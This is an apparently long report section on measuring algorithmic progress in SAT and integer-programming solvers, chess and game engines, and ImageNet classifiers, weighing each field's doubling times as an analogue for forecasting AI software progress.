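Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, asked whether two decades of better software had improved SAT solving more than two decades of better hardware. They compared three modern solvers on a 1999 Pentium III with three old solvers on a 2019 server, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of the same 200 problems. They also ran the old solvers on the old machine and the modern solvers on the new one.

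| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (Grasp, zChaff, siege) | 73, 48, 37 | 76, 71, 93 |
| Modern solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL, MapleSat19) | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |

The modern solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Both teams reached 124 when counting every problem that at least one of their three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

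The other two combinations make it harder to separate the contributions of hardware and software. Old solvers on the old computer averaged 53 problems, so new hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. MapleSat19 did best on the new computer but worst of the modern solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines. Grasp solved only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer.

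The result also depends on where the comparison starts. All three old solvers already used some form of conflict learning, in which a solver records why it reached a dead end so that it can avoid similar ones. Fichte and colleagues tested three other early solvers but left them out of the contest. The best of those solved fewer than 20 problems even on the 2019 computer, so software's measured share of the improvement would have been much larger if the contest had used them.

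SAT researchers disagree about how much progress there has been in recent years. Biere (2023) reports that Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva see no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere reran 24 past competition winners on identical hardware and concluded that solvers were still getting faster. AI Index (2021), an annual survey of AI, ran 15 solvers on 400 problems and found the same for 2016 to 2020, with both winners and average entrants improving. These positions are compatible, because many small refinements can add up to a large gain without any breakthrough.

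### Linear and mixed integer solvers, 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured running time directly in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. For each problem, they compared the fastest of several commercial solvers from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020 on the same modern computer. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were on average about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed integer programs. They also ran old software on old and new machines, and estimated the speedup from hardware at about 20-fold.

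Over twenty years, these gains work out as follows:

- linear programming: 20 ÷ log₂(9) ≈ 6.3 years per doubling
- mixed integer programming: 20 ÷ log₂(50) ≈ 3.5 years per doubling
- hardware: 20 ÷ log₂(20) ≈ 4.6 years per doubling

On a logarithmic scale, the software share is 42% for linear and 57% for mixed integer programming.

The hardware figure casts doubt on the two-year doubling time that forecasters use for SAT algorithms. *Estimating Idea Production* bases that number on the claims that SAT algorithms kept up with hardware and that hardware doubles every two years under Moore's law. At that rate, the 2019 computer would be about a thousand times as fast as the 1999 one. Koch and colleagues ran actual solvers and found a far smaller gain. Their old Pentium III had almost twice the clock speed of the one in the SAT contest, so the hardware gain over the contest machine may have been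 nearer 40-fold than 20-fold. To match a 20- to 40-fold gain over those 20 years, SAT algorithms would have had to double in performance every 3.8 to 4.6 years. This estimate is rough, but better grounded than two years.

### Problems that the old solvers could not finish

The 50-fold average leaves out the most impressive progress. Of 240 problems in a standard mixed integer collection from 2017, 149 were too hard for any of the old solvers to finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues excluded these problems because the speedup can't be calculated without knowing how long the old solvers would have needed.

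Including unfinished runs requires an assumption about how long they would have taken, and the measured speedup depends on that assumption. If every unfinished run counts as having taken the time allowed, a one-hour limit gives a 37-fold speedup and a 24-hour limit gives 335-fold. Some solver contests penalise unfinished runs by counting them as many times the limit. With a hundredfold penalty and the 24-hour limit, the speedup is 8,125-fold. The corresponding doubling times are 3.8, 2.4 and 1.5 years, all from the same solvers and the same collection of problems. Koch and colleagues reject the penalised figures as measures of speed, and a forecaster should too. The 335-fold figure is more defensible, since counting unfinished runs at the limit probably understates how long the old solvers would have taken.

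Linear programming has less of this hidden progress. With enough time and memory, the old solvers finished every linear test problem that the new ones could.

Other features of the design tend to inflate the measured gain. The new solvers could use eight processor cores while most of the old code could use only one, so part of the "algorithmic" gain comes from hardware that the old programs couldn't use. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on the public test collections. Koch and colleagues also dropped mixed integer problems that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours.

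### The same field at different times

Koch and colleagues also summarise older tests of the commercial solver CPLEX, and Ho and colleagues cite an earlier one for linear programming. These are the implied doubling times:

| Type of problem | Period | Algorithmic speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–1995 | over 1,000× | under 8.5 months |
| Linear | 1997–2001 | 2.3× | 3.3 years |
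| Linear | 2001–2020 | 9× | 6.3 years |
| Mixed integer | 1991–2007 | 68× | 2.6 years |
| Mixed integer | 1997–2002 | 12× | 1.4 years |
| Mixed integer | 2002–2012 | 4.7× | 4.5 years |
| Mixed integer | 2001–2020 | 50× | 3.5 years |

The tests used different problems and time limits, so the rows don't form a consistent series, but the slowdown in linear programming is too large for those differences to explain. In the early 1990s, linear programming algorithms improved about as fast as language models did between 2012 and 2023. Within a decade, the pace had fallen several-fold. According to slides from Gurobi (2017), practitioners regard linear programming as solved.

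The table's 68-fold gain for mixed integer solvers from 1991 to 2007 is hard to reconcile with Grace's report of yearly doubling over the same CPLEX versions, apparently on the same collection of 1,852 problems. Sixteen doublings would be a 65,000-fold gain, about a thousand times the table's figure. The treatment of unfinished problems may explain the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the collection within the time limit, so a direct comparison of the first and last versions cuts off most of the 1991 running times. Comparing each version with the next and multiplying the gains would avoid much of this truncation. The 13-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown took from Bixby's data therefore depends heavily on method, and quoting it as a plain measurement of how fast these solvers improved would be misleading.

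### How most algorithms improve

SAT and mixed integer programming attracted decades of work because they are useful. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied how algorithms improve in general. They drew important problems from 57 textbooks and used 1,137 research papers to trace the methods for solving each one. This gave them 113 families, each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

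They compared algorithms without running them, by working out how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case. A simple way to sort a list takes a number of steps proportional to n², and a better one takes n log n. Switching to the better one reduces the number of steps by a factor of n ÷ log₂(n), which is about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion.

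As a result, the study has no single answer to whether algorithms improve faster than hardware:

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Median doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The upper figure in the 30 to 43% range is for problems of size one billion, though people, including Ho and colleagues, often quote the whole range as if it applied to problems of size one million. The median algorithm family outpaces hardware improvement only at problem sizes above about one trillion.

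Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement at any of these sizes. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose number of steps grew far more slowly. Because rates vary so widely, the average across families is a poor guide to any single field.

Improvements were also rare, averaging 1.44 per family after the first algorithm. One family concerns the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers cut the steps required from n³ to n. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method has to read the whole list. Sherry and Thompson found that overall progress slowed after the 1970s, and suggest that some families had reached their theoretical optimum while others had run out of easier discoveries.

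Sherry and Thompson's worst-case measure can miss practical improvements. In linear programming, the ellipsoid method has a better worst-case guarantee than the widely used simplex method. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) explains that nobody has made the ellipsoid method work well on real problems, and that researchers got far better results from a version of simplex without the guarantee. Sherry and Thompson also count a move from one exponential method to another as no improvement, since both are impractical on large inputs. The known methods for SAT and mixed integer programming are exponential in the worst case, so their gains would score zero. Some algorithm families that show no improvement on this measure may therefore have improved a good deal on the problems people actually solve.

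### The argument over relevance

Supporters of using these fields as the analogue can point to reruns that separate software gains from hardware gains. This separation is much harder for frontier AI, where compute grew as algorithms improved. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that gains from rising compute can be mistaken for software progress, making the returns to research look too high. The SAT competitions also guard against the tuning that worried Grace by using new problems, which made up at least 75% of the problems in recent years (Biere, Fleury and Froleyks, 2023).

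Classical computing also contains fields that stalled. A forecaster who studies only neural networks will see mostly rapid progress and may not consider how a fast field slows down. Koch and colleagues describe one way this happens in solver design, where each new idea now helps a smaller subset of problems.

Sceptics reply that the slowdown comes from the kind of problem these programs solve. The programs follow hand-designed procedures and must return an exact answer, or at least prove how close they are to one. Sherry and Thompson excluded algorithms that give approximate answers, which rules out neural network training. An exact procedure for a fixed problem can reach a proven limit, as the maximum subarray algorithms did. Nobody knows where such a limit lies for language models, and their developers keep changing what they want the models to do.

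The relationship with hardware also differs. Much research on mixed integer solvers aims to reduce the number of branches, while newer processors mainly let solvers explore more branches at once. Koch and colleagues say the two kinds of progress therefore no longer reinforce each other as they used to. As of 2020, they knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most neural networks. This has begun to change. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a linear programming solver built for graphics processors, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites such work as evidence that progress continues. Linear programming could speed up again after two slow decades, so even its slowdown is an uncertain guide for forecasting AI progress.

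The sceptics have the better argument about the rate of progress. The solver rates are well measured and therefore reliable for solvers, but hand-written search procedures don't improve in the same way as trained models. The supporters are right that these records are useful for studying how measurement choices affect a rate and how a mature field behaves.

### Verdict on the six tests

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
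|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fail | Programmers write the methods, and a better solver doesn't require a new training run |
| Scope | Partial | One solver serves many industries, but only for problems stated in a fixed mathematical form |
| Measurement | Pass for linear and mixed integer programming, partial for the rest | The SAT contest counted problems solved, and Sherry and Thompson counted theoretical steps |
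| Inputs | Fail | *Estimating Idea Production* had to use the number of authors of published papers, which misses commercial developers who don't publish |
| Hardware | Mixed | Reruns isolate software well, but hardware improved only 20-fold in twenty years |
| Selection | Pass for Sherry and Thompson, partial for the solvers | Textbooks supplied the families, but Koch and colleagues dropped problems that defeated the new solvers |

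Because of the hardware result, the software share of progress measured for mixed integer algorithms can't be applied to language models. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year for language models' training compute, which is a 20-fold increase in two years. If compute had grown that fast while mixed integer algorithms improved at their measured rate, the algorithms would have accounted for about 12% of progress instead of 57%.

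These rates belong at the slow end of a forecaster's range. A 3.5-year doubling time gives a 2.7-fold gain over five years, compared with 140-fold for the 8.4-month doubling time estimated for language models. Progress would be that slow only if frontier AI improved the way a mature solver field does, and a forecaster who expects this should give a reason beyond the history of solvers.

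## Game engines as the analogue

Chess engines, like solvers, search through huge numbers of combinations. But in 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, gave it a small neural network to judge positions, a job previously done by hand-written rules, and kept measuring its strength in the same way. Few other fields have a continuous record across such a change.

A game engine has two main parts. The search works through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation estimates who is winning in each position where the search stops. A faster computer lets the engine examine more positions per move. Better software lets it skip more useless positions or judge each position more accurately.

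### From rating points to compute

Chess players and engines have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player with a lead of d points should score on average:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

An Elo lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of them. Yearly percentage growth in an engine's rating is therefore meaningless.

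*Estimating Idea Production* converts Stockfish's Elo gains with this rule:

compute-equivalent gain = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

Doubling compute adds 143 × ln(2) ≈ 99 points. A gain of 200 points is equivalent to about 4 times as much compute, and a gain of 500 points to about 33 times as much.

The figure of 143 is the slope of a line fitted to results from very small speed-ups, with speed on a logarithmic scale. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish wiki, reports that making the engine 4%, 8% and 16% faster gained 4.7, 12.2 and 20.9 points, each with a margin of error of about 2.6. Each side had one minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Using the slope for a hundredfold speed-up means extrapolating far beyond 16%.

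The constant also changes with the time control, which is the thinking time each side gets. In ten-second games, the same calculation gives a constant of about 210, or 146 points per doubling. In an older test of one-minute games, Stockfish gained 218 points from having eight times as long to think, or 73 points per doubling. The rule would convert those 218 points into only a 4.6-fold gain.

Playing strength has an even larger effect. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine and played each weakened copy against the one before. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, reduced its strength by 14 points, and the last, from 8,500, reduced it by 335. Extra compute clearly helps a weak player far more than a strong one, although the steps in between are uneven, partly because Hippke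 played only 100 games for some of them.

Developers can avoid the conversion by giving the older engine more time until the two are equal. The wiki page reports such a test for Stockfish 14 (July 2021) and Stockfish 17 (September 2024), along with ordinary matches between them. These are the rates that follow for the 38 months between the two releases:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Doubling time |
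|---|---|---|
| Elo lead of 72 points, one-minute games from balanced openings | 1.6× | 53 months |
| Elo lead of 164 points, one-minute games from unbalanced openings | 3.1× | 23 months |
| Extra time for version 14, ten-second games | 6× | 15 months |
| Extra time for version 14, one-minute games | 16× | 10 months |

The Elo leads differ because strong engines usually draw from a balanced opening, which hides how much better one of them is. The results with extra time are more trustworthy because they don't depend on how anyone defines Elo. The 16-fold figure is partly extrapolated, because the developers' largest handicap was eightfold and version 17 still came out ahead.

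A flat rating curve among top chess engines is therefore weak evidence that algorithms have stopped improving. Stockfish gained only 61 points between these two versions on the one-minute list of the Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent set of ratings.

### The long record and the jump of 2020

Grace reports that chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with half of the gain due to hardware. This implies that if hardware speed doubled about every two years, software efficiency did too.

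Progress over this period was fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings and found no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years. Hippke suspects that this jump is an artefact of the Swedish list, since similar lists don't show it.

*Estimating Idea Production* tracks Stockfish in more detail, using 255 estimates of its strength between 2013 and 2024. Converted with the 143-point rule, these estimates show software efficiency growing by about 55% a year, or doubling every 19 months. They also show a large jump in 2020.

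The jump came in August 2020, when the developers added NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had devised the technique two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, the engine examined 46% fewer positions per second and lost 68 points. The shortcut is much of the reason a neural network is fast enough to use inside a search on an ordinary processor.

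According to the wiki page, Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, was 174 to 217 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in very fast games, depending on the openings. The previous update had added only 24 to 32. In the Computer Chess Index, the gain was smaller in longer games, falling from 168 points in eight-second games to 105 in one-minute games and 90 in games of over two minutes. By the 143-point rule, 105 points amount to a little over one doubling of efficiency in under eight months.

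Progress was also faster after the jump. In one of the wiki's fast tournaments, Stockfish gained 231 points in the four years from version 7 to version 11, and 222 points in the 19 months from version 12 to version 15. Each later point also corresponded to a larger increase in compute. With a 20% handicap in thinking time, version 11 lost about 41 points, but version 15 lost only about 25.

A forecaster probably could not have predicted the 2020 jump from the chess record alone. *Estimating Idea Production* fitted a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, but jumps as large as the one in 2020 seldom appeared in the model's simulated histories. When fitted without the 2020 data, the model almost ruled out large jumps. A forecaster who also followed shogi would have had better warning.

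The efficiency figures count only the compute Stockfish uses while playing (inference), not the compute used to train its network. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the developers used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero, so some of the gain in playing efficiency depends on a large amount of earlier computation. The Stockfish series counts the whole gain as software, though a participant in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025) asked whether neural networks are a software or a hardware advance, since graphics processors had made them practical.

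### Old engines on new machines

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, asked how much of the measured gain in software comes from engines being better on any computer and how much from their making better use of fast ones. He wanted to separate the two because a forecaster who expects a huge increase in software research needs to know how much algorithms would improve without faster hardware.

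Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the result is how little compute the new engine needs to equal it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the result is how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. If the new engine needed only a hundredth of the compute in the first match, but the old engine needed 10,000 times as much in the second, much of the progress would be adaptation to faster hardware. Christiano noted that the first match might understate progress, because developers stop optimizing engines for slow computers.

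Hippke tried several versions of this experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In fast games, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. That is five doublings in eight years, or one every 19 months, the same rate as in *Estimating Idea Production*. The agreement is encouraging because Hippke's test didn't use the 143-point rule.

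The rule gives a much wider range for the same two engines. They were 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's tests, which pit versions of the engine against each other, and 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many other engines. The rule converts these gaps to gains of 83-fold and 14-fold. The Stockfish developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

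To compare engines over a longer period, Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a rented modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, putting it about 941 Elo points behind. Hippke calculated that Rebel was only 274 points stronger on the server than on a 1994 Pentium, despite having about 200 times as much compute. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on a modern machine was therefore 1,215 points, of which Hippke attributed 23% to hardware and 77% to software.

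Software's share is smaller, at 56%, when progress is measured in compute instead of Elo. In a separate test, Rebel needed about 800 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, which equals 9.6 doublings from software, compared with 7.6 from hardware. The Elo calculation gives software a larger share because Rebel, the older engine, gains little from additional compute at a high level.

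Other comparisons of Elo gains produce different results. The blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* describes a test by Robert Hyatt of his engine, Crafty. On the same machine, the new version was 360 points stronger than the one from 15 years earlier. Computers had become about 1,000 times as fast over that time, which would add another 800 points at 80 points per doubling. *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, a post on the forum TalkChess, adds up the gains from matches between engines from 1987 to 2017.

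| Comparison | Span | Share of the Elo gain due to software |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Crafty | 15 years | 31% |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 years | 50% to 70% |
| Matches over four intervals | 30 years | 67% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 25 years | 77% |

In the 30-year series, software's share rose from 40% in the earliest interval to 87% in the latest. The post attributes this rise to a few strong engines that appeared after 2002. Diminishing returns to compute would also raise software's share over time, even if algorithms improved at a constant rate. Hyatt's estimate favors hardware, because he assumed that each of the ten doublings of speed was worth 80 points. The usual claim that chess progress was half hardware and half software summarizes these results fairly, but forecasters should not treat that split as constant.

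Hippke's later runs with Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995, come closest to answering Christiano's question. Stockfish 8 matched Fritz's 1995 level of play with about one-fiftieth of the compute. This means compute efficiency doubled about every 3.5 years over roughly 20 years, far slower than the 19 months measured between modern versions of Stockfish. Fritz compares much worse at a modern level of play, which it can hardly reach with any practical amount of compute. Much of the measured progress in chess therefore seems to have been adaptation to faster machines, although these tests used Stockfish unmodified, and tuning it for old processors would have narrowed the difference.

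This affects which rate a forecaster should use. The slower rate better fits a scenario where research continues but the supply of chips stays fixed. When compute is also growing, as it has for frontier AI, developers can adapt their methods to it, so the faster rate is a better guide.

### Go, Dota and video games

Go programs had been improving steadily for decades when AlphaGo, a DeepMind system that combined search with trained neural networks, beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016. A commenter on Christiano's question pointed out that KataGo, a later open-source program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search. The commenter said older programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters. If so, nobody can state the compute-equivalent gain at that level, because no amount of compute that anyone has tried has made the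 older programs play that well.

The commenter concluded that experiments with old chess engines would reveal little about AI unless they involved training neural networks. Christiano disagreed, because he was mainly interested in how much improvement a given increase in research brings, and he thought similar returns across several kinds of software would be evidence about neural networks too. His argument is a reasonable defence of using chess to estimate r, but it gives weaker support for using chess's rate of progress.

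Hernandez and Brown roughly estimated how quickly the training of game-playing systems became more compute-efficient. For Go, they estimate that efficiency doubled every 4 months, based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the training compute. For Dota 2, a video game played by teams of five, they estimate a doubling time of 25 days, based on a fivefold reduction in compute when OpenAI trained its system a second time.

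Each of these rates comes from only two systems built by the same developer. OpenAI kept changing its code while it trained the original Dota system, and the second run started from scratch with the finished code, so part of the saving came from not repeating earlier detours. The Dota rate of one doubling every 25 days should not be extrapolated, because efficiency would then grow about 10²²-fold in five years.

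There is a broader record for reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes its figures from a 2021 study by Florian Dorner, who used published learning curves to find how much practice each algorithm needed to reach a given score. The practice needed halved about every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the software received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

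These figures measure samples, not compute. A sample is one step of practice, in which the system observes the game, acts and sees the result. Researchers can reduce the number of samples by training on each one many times, using a larger network, or having the system practise in its own simulation of the game, but all of these take more compute. An algorithm that needs half as many samples but does four times as much work on each uses twice as much compute. Epoch AI therefore warns that sample efficiency doesn't match the quantity its model of AI research requires.

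Sample efficiency is useful in itself when practice is expensive, as it is for a physical robot. It may also track compute efficiency more closely for reasoning models than it did for Atari, because reasoning models have to write out every attempt at a problem. Needing fewer attempts would save compute as long as the attempts don't become much longer.

### How the game players do on the six tests

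| Test | Chess engines | Learned players (Go, Dota, video games) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fail before 2020 and partial since, because people still write the search | Pass |
| Scope | Fail: one game with fixed rules | Fail for Go and Dota, partial for methods tested on many games |
| Measurement | Pass when the older engine gets extra time, partial for converted Elo ratings | Partial: two systems each for Go and Dota, and samples instead of compute for the rest |
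| Inputs | Partial: excellent records since 2013, but slow growth | Fail: at best, a count of authors of published papers |
| Hardware | Partial: reruns separate it from software, but the figures omit the cost of training networks | Partial: training compute is known for a few systems, but much of the older record mixes hardware and software |
| Selection | Partial: researchers chose chess for its long and steady record | Fail for Go and Dota, which are famous successes, and partial for the rest |

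Chess has the best data on research inputs. Fishtest, which tries out proposed changes to Stockfish by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers, logs every test. *Estimating Idea Production* uses tests per day as its measure of research effort and estimates that r is slightly below 1. But tests per day grew by only 23% a year, far more slowly than the training compute of language models.

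Selection could bias the chess rate downwards. Another commenter on Christiano's question argued that a field can only have such a long and consistent record if no breakthrough ever solved its problem outright. Chess engines improved through many small tricks specific to chess. Fields that advanced by sudden leaps would be harder to plot, and forecasters would be less likely to notice them.

The best-supported figure from chess for inference efficiency is a doubling time of 19 months. That gives a ninefold gain over five years, more than mixed integer solvers achieved and far less than early language models did. A forecaster who uses this figure should also assign some probability to a jump like the one in 2020, and look for the likely source of such a jump in neighbouring fields as well as in the field's own record.

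## Image classification as the analogue

Image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories such as "lorry" or "beagle", had relied on neural networks for eight years when Stockfish adopted one in 2020. Forecasters have used both 16 months and 9 months as the doubling time for computer vision, but these figures come from two studies that measured progress in different ways.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

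ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The version used in both studies has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes it as the most famous example of a common task, in which research groups train programs on the same examples and compare scores on the same test images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a program ranks the correct label first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct label in its top five.

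In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network with 60 million parameters. A neural network had already recognised handwriting with over 99% accuracy eight years earlier, but AlexNet was more accurate on ImageNet than any earlier system, and it set off a wave of interest in neural networks.

### Counting the operations

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation later networks needed to match AlexNet. They took public code for 15 networks, including AlexNet, and trained each one from scratch, mostly with the settings suggested in the code. They then found how many epochs (full passes through the training images) each network took to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of their retrained AlexNet. The developers of a sixteenth network, EfficientNet, supplied its figures. The calculation is:

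training compute = epochs × images per epoch × operations per image

AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Each epoch had the same number of images for both, so AlexNet's training used about 44 times as many operations: (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39).

| Network | Year | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Saving compared with AlexNet |
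|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The 16-month trend is based on the six networks that were the most efficient of their time, and no network tested beat GoogLeNet's efficiency between 2014 and 2017. ResNet-50 needed about twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet, although it ended up more accurate than either. VGG-11 also ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took longer to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Measuring efficiency against a low, fixed target misses these gains in final accuracy.

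Inference efficiency improved at a similar pace. By 2017, a version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with an 18th of the operations per image, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown had few data points for inference and called this part of their work a shallow investigation.

Training efficiency improved 44-fold over seven years, while Moore's law produced an 11-fold gain, so algorithms account for 61% of the combined improvement on a logarithmic scale. Comparing the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 with the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs, many of which did not involve images, lowers that share to roughly 20%.

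Small choices in the experiment affect the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs. If its creators had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 17 months. For every network they trained except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much a network changes at each training step, which often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient. EfficientNet's design came from an automated search through many possible networks, and the 44-fold figure excludes the compute used in that search.

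Other choices probably make progress look too slow. The public version of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original, and nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly. The trend also starts after AlexNet's own breakthrough. Hernandez and Brown argue that new capabilities of this kind could add a further factor of 100 or more, but they could not measure this.

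### Fitting a curve to published results

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining networks. They extended an existing dataset of 124 ImageNet classifiers, recording each one's date, top-1 accuracy, number of training images and training compute. Most papers didn't report compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design or from its hardware and training time.

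They then fitted a model based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a network's performance and its compute and data. In simplified form:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is effective compute, and D is effective data, which is expressed similarly but with the number of images in place of compute. Because the model multiplies the two curves, having too few images can limit accuracy no matter how much compute a developer uses.

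Doubling the training compute raises C by 0.154 × ln(2), or about 0.107, and a year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159. Better algorithms therefore match a doubling of compute in about 0.107 ÷ 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8 months. The 9-month figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu refitting the model to many random resamples of their data, which gave an average of 8.95 months. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Over five years, algorithmic progress would be equivalent to a 5-fold increase in compute at the slow end of that interval and a more than 100,000-fold increase at the fast end.

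They found little evidence that newer algorithms could learn from fewer images. This is consistent with the retraining results, in which EfficientNet saved most of its compute by making fewer passes through the same images.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their model that algorithms improved at a constant rate. They had too little data, most of it from later years, to estimate each year separately. Forecasters therefore can't use the result as evidence that progress was steady, a conclusion Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against.

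### Dividing the credit

How much of the gain in accuracy we attribute to algorithms, and how much to compute and data, depends on the order in which we add them. In an invented example, an old classifier scores 60%. A new algorithm alone would raise this to 70%, more compute alone to 68%, and both together to 84%. If we add the algorithm first, we credit it with 10 points and compute with 14. If we add compute first, we credit compute with 8 points and the algorithm with 16.

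A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average contribution over every possible order. Here it is 13 points for the algorithm and 11 for compute. With three causes there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model to predict the accuracy at each step and divided the improvement between pairs of well-known networks:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
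|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No change in data |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ViT-H/14 is a large Transformer for images. Across all the pairs of models examined, algorithms were credited with roughly 25 to 70% of the improvement and compute with 30 to 55%. Data was credited with 10 to 30% where the training set had grown. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute more in the later ones.

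These are shares of an improvement in accuracy, so they aren't interchangeable with software shares calculated from compute. For a rough conversion, AlexNet used about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives 4 × 10²¹ for ViT-H/14, published about nine years later. Compute therefore doubled about 13 times. Over the same nine years, a 9-month doubling time for algorithms gives 12 more doublings and a software share of 48%. If the doubling time is 16 months, algorithms add just under 7 and the share is 34%.

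### Why one field has two rates

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being too easy a target. An old method can usually reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but it may need an enormous amount to match the latest networks, if it can match them at all. Hernandez and Brown held the target at AlexNet's level, while the statistical model is also fitted to later state-of-the-art networks.

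Progress is faster at higher accuracy levels, but this explains less of the gap with Hernandez and Brown's estimate than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own model, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halves every 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy (slightly below AlexNet's level), every 6.7 months at 80%, and every 5.4 months at 84%. The halving time drops sharply only at 88%, just above the best networks trained without extra data, where it is 0.67 months. Even at AlexNet's level, their model implies progress about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown measured.

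Hernandez and Brown also tested a harder target, matching ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. The compute needed to do this fell tenfold in about four years. They give the doubling time for efficiency as 17 months, although a tenfold fall in exactly four years implies about 14. Both figures are close to the AlexNet result.

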